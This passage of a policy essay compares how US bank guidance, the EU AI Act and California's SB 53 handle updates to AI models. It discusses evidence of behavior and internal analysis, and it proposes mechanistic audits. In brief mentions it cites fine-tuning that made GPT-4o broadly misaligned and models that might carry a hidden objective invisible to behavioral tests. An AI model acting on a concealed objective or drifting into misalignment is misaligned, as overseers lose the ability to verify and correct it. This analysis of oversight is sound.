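US bank supervisors have come closest to asking for both kinds of evidence. In guidance issued in 2011, they told banks to check a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data made sense, and to compare its predictions with what happened. A simple lending model might multiply an applicant's income and debts by fixed weights and add the results to get a credit score. If larger debts raised the score, a reviewer could object before anyone defaulted on a loan. But reading a short formula that people wrote is much easier than finding out what a language model has learned.

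The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced the 2011 guidance. It also replaced 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps both checks, but when a model's theory is hard to evaluate, a bank can use alternatives such as analyzing the model's internals with interpretability measures or comparing it with other models.

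The guidance puts more weight on who checks the model. It recommends "effective challenge", which means review by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. By that standard, OpenAI's testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had the expertise but apparently lacked the standing to get it changed.

The supervisors do not approve each model. They will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, though they can act against unsafe practices. For fifteen years they have asked for theory as well as results, but they left generative and agentic AI, including language models, out of the guidance's scope because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

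### Europe and California

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment do not count, much as under the FDA's plans. Providers of most high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves.

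For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power as the main test. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations. Suppose the polite chatbot began as a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its developer fine-tuned it once through 4,000 conversations of 500 tokens each:

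original: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

update: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁷

The update would have to be about 2.5 million times larger to reach the threshold. This threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to how much an update changes a model's behavior. For example, Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with only 6,000 coding examples.

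Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have continuing duties to evaluate them, test them adversarially and reduce large-scale risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report before release, and update it if anything, including further training, materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The Code lists evaluation methods such as question sets, red-teaming, simulations and models with planted behaviors, and companies may add analysis of the model's internals but do not have to.

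California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law leaves these large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely determine when a modified model needs a new report.

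Under SB 53, no state official has to approve the model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, contrast the law with SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have introduced outside checks but that the governor vetoed. They also list civil penalties among the provisions SB 53 dropped, but the attorney general can still seek up to $1 million per violation.

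| Regime | What triggers review | Evidence required | Internal analysis | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | A significant change to a device, unless an authorized plan covers it | Tests against pass marks set in advance; data and retraining methods | Absent | The FDA reviews the plan; the manufacturer tests each update |
| US bank guidance | Usually first use; later checks depend on changes and performance | Conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, both recommended | Optional | Independent experts chosen by the bank |
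| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Technical documentation, risk management and test results | Absent | Usually the provider; outside bodies for some systems |
| EU AI Act and Code, most powerful general-purpose models | Release, then changes that undermine the safety case | Evaluations, adversarial tests and risk assessment | Optional | The AI Office, and often outside evaluators |
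| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Transparency report; risk assessments from large developers | Optional | No prior approval; the attorney general can enforce |

None of the rules in the table would require review of the polite chatbot. It is not a medical device, bank guidance excludes it, its purpose is not high-risk, its update is tiny, and its developer did not train a frontier model.

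### Changes that never trigger a review

Regulators could base the trigger on behavior instead of computing power. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioral shift as a change in some measure *B* that exceeds a chosen threshold ε between one version and the next:

|*B*(new) − *B*(previous)| > ε

They propose this as the starting point for an explanation, but it could also trigger a review. In their example, a medical chatbot goes from recommending urgent care in 90% of emergencies to 20%. However, a regulator that compared each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline. If ε is 10 percentage points and each of ten updates lowers the rate by 5 points, the rate falls from 90% to 40% without triggering a review. Also comparing each version with the original, as the FDA recommends, would trigger one at the third update.

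A model that learns from its users would have no separate versions to compare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current AI rules assume a clear line between development and deployment. This is somewhat overstated, because the FDA's guidance covers devices that retrain themselves automatically and suggests limits on how far they may change. But the concern applies to general-purpose models if they start learning from their users, which the article predicts will take some time.

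The article suggests automatically re-evaluating a model when it drifts too far from the version that evaluators tested. It also proposes monitoring internal structure. If analysts knew which 50 features implement refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps catch damage before it affected behavior. The tools for this do not yet exist. Even if they did, intact features might not mean that the model still refuses, because later learning could bypass them, much as safety training bypassed the toxic units in Andrew Lee and colleagues' study.

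### Eight requirements for a mechanistic audit

A regulator who wanted to require internal analysis would have to define an adequate audit. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, proposes eight requirements. Under these requirements, subject experts define the safety properties, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. The auditors then explain their findings in terms the experts understand and estimate how much the explanation covers. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and look for side effects.

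People who know the refund policy would say which promises the polite chatbot must never make. Auditors would find the computation that produces those promises, then tell the retailer how it works and how much of the behavior they could not explain. After any repair, they would check whether further training brought the fault back and whether the chatbot's answers about warranties had changed.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot automatically locate circuits at scale, and they cannot faithfully translate circuits into concepts from the subject area with measured coverage. Both steps fall in the middle of the audit, so a developer cannot make up for these failures by doing the other steps well. Auditors who have not found the right circuit have nothing to explain to the retailer. Even when they have a clear explanation, the retailer cannot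 tell whether it accounts for 90% of refund decisions or 40% unless coverage is measured.

### A rule that nobody can satisfy

If legislators made all eight requirements a condition of release, a strict regulator would have to block nearly every update to a large model, including ones that fixed known faults. A lenient regulator would probably accept whatever analysis companies could produce, and companies would learn what kind of file it accepts.

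The EU AI Act already leaves room for the second outcome. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but the Act sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a map showing which parts of an input influenced the output could satisfy a loose reading of this rule. Filing such a map might achieve little, since scrambled charts had little effect on deployment ratings in Kaur and colleagues' survey.

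This is a strong objection to requiring a complete mechanistic explanation, but a much weaker one to asking developers to report what internal analysis they did and how much it covered. Developers can report that today, and a poor result need not block the update.

Behavioral evidence can also lead to empty compliance. Seth and Sankarapu accept it for narrow claims, such as limits on bias, but not for the absence of a hidden objective. They reviewed 21 laws and other instruments and judged that SB 53's claims about catastrophic capability presume access that independent verifiers do not have. SB 53 and the EU Act mainly require developers to assess and report risks, so developers can comply without proving that a model has no hidden objective. Readers may then mistake a completed assessment for that proof.

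Seth and Sankarapu would start with a voluntary trial. A developer would make a testable claim, for instance that its model refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it with ordinary refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that ranks a relevant prompt above an irrelevant one at least 95% of the time
- an experiment showing that removing certain components greatly reduces refusals
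- a before-and-after comparison showing that the mechanism emerged during safety training

An outside verifier would try to reproduce these results on secure hardware, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome either way. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not for much larger ones.

The trial would give verifiers useful practice, but its tests need work. The medical model that missed more than half the hazards despite a nearly perfect probe would pass a similar probe test. A good model might fail the third test, because Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning often strengthens an existing mechanism. The trial also covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test prompts, which include claims about refusals but not the claim that a model has no hidden objective, the one that motivated the proposal.

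Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their plan to be that it could replace weak behavioral assurances with weak mechanistic ones. They hope that agreement among three kinds of evidence will reduce this risk, though all three could share the same mistake. A compulsory rule might also remain in force after it is no longer needed. Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, but acknowledge that better training might eventually remove some of the failures that now make it necessary.

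If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have regulators ask developers to support narrower claims. The polite chatbot's developer could then report that the chatbot gave no forbidden refunds in 3,000 test conversations, without having to certify that it has no hidden tendency to give them.
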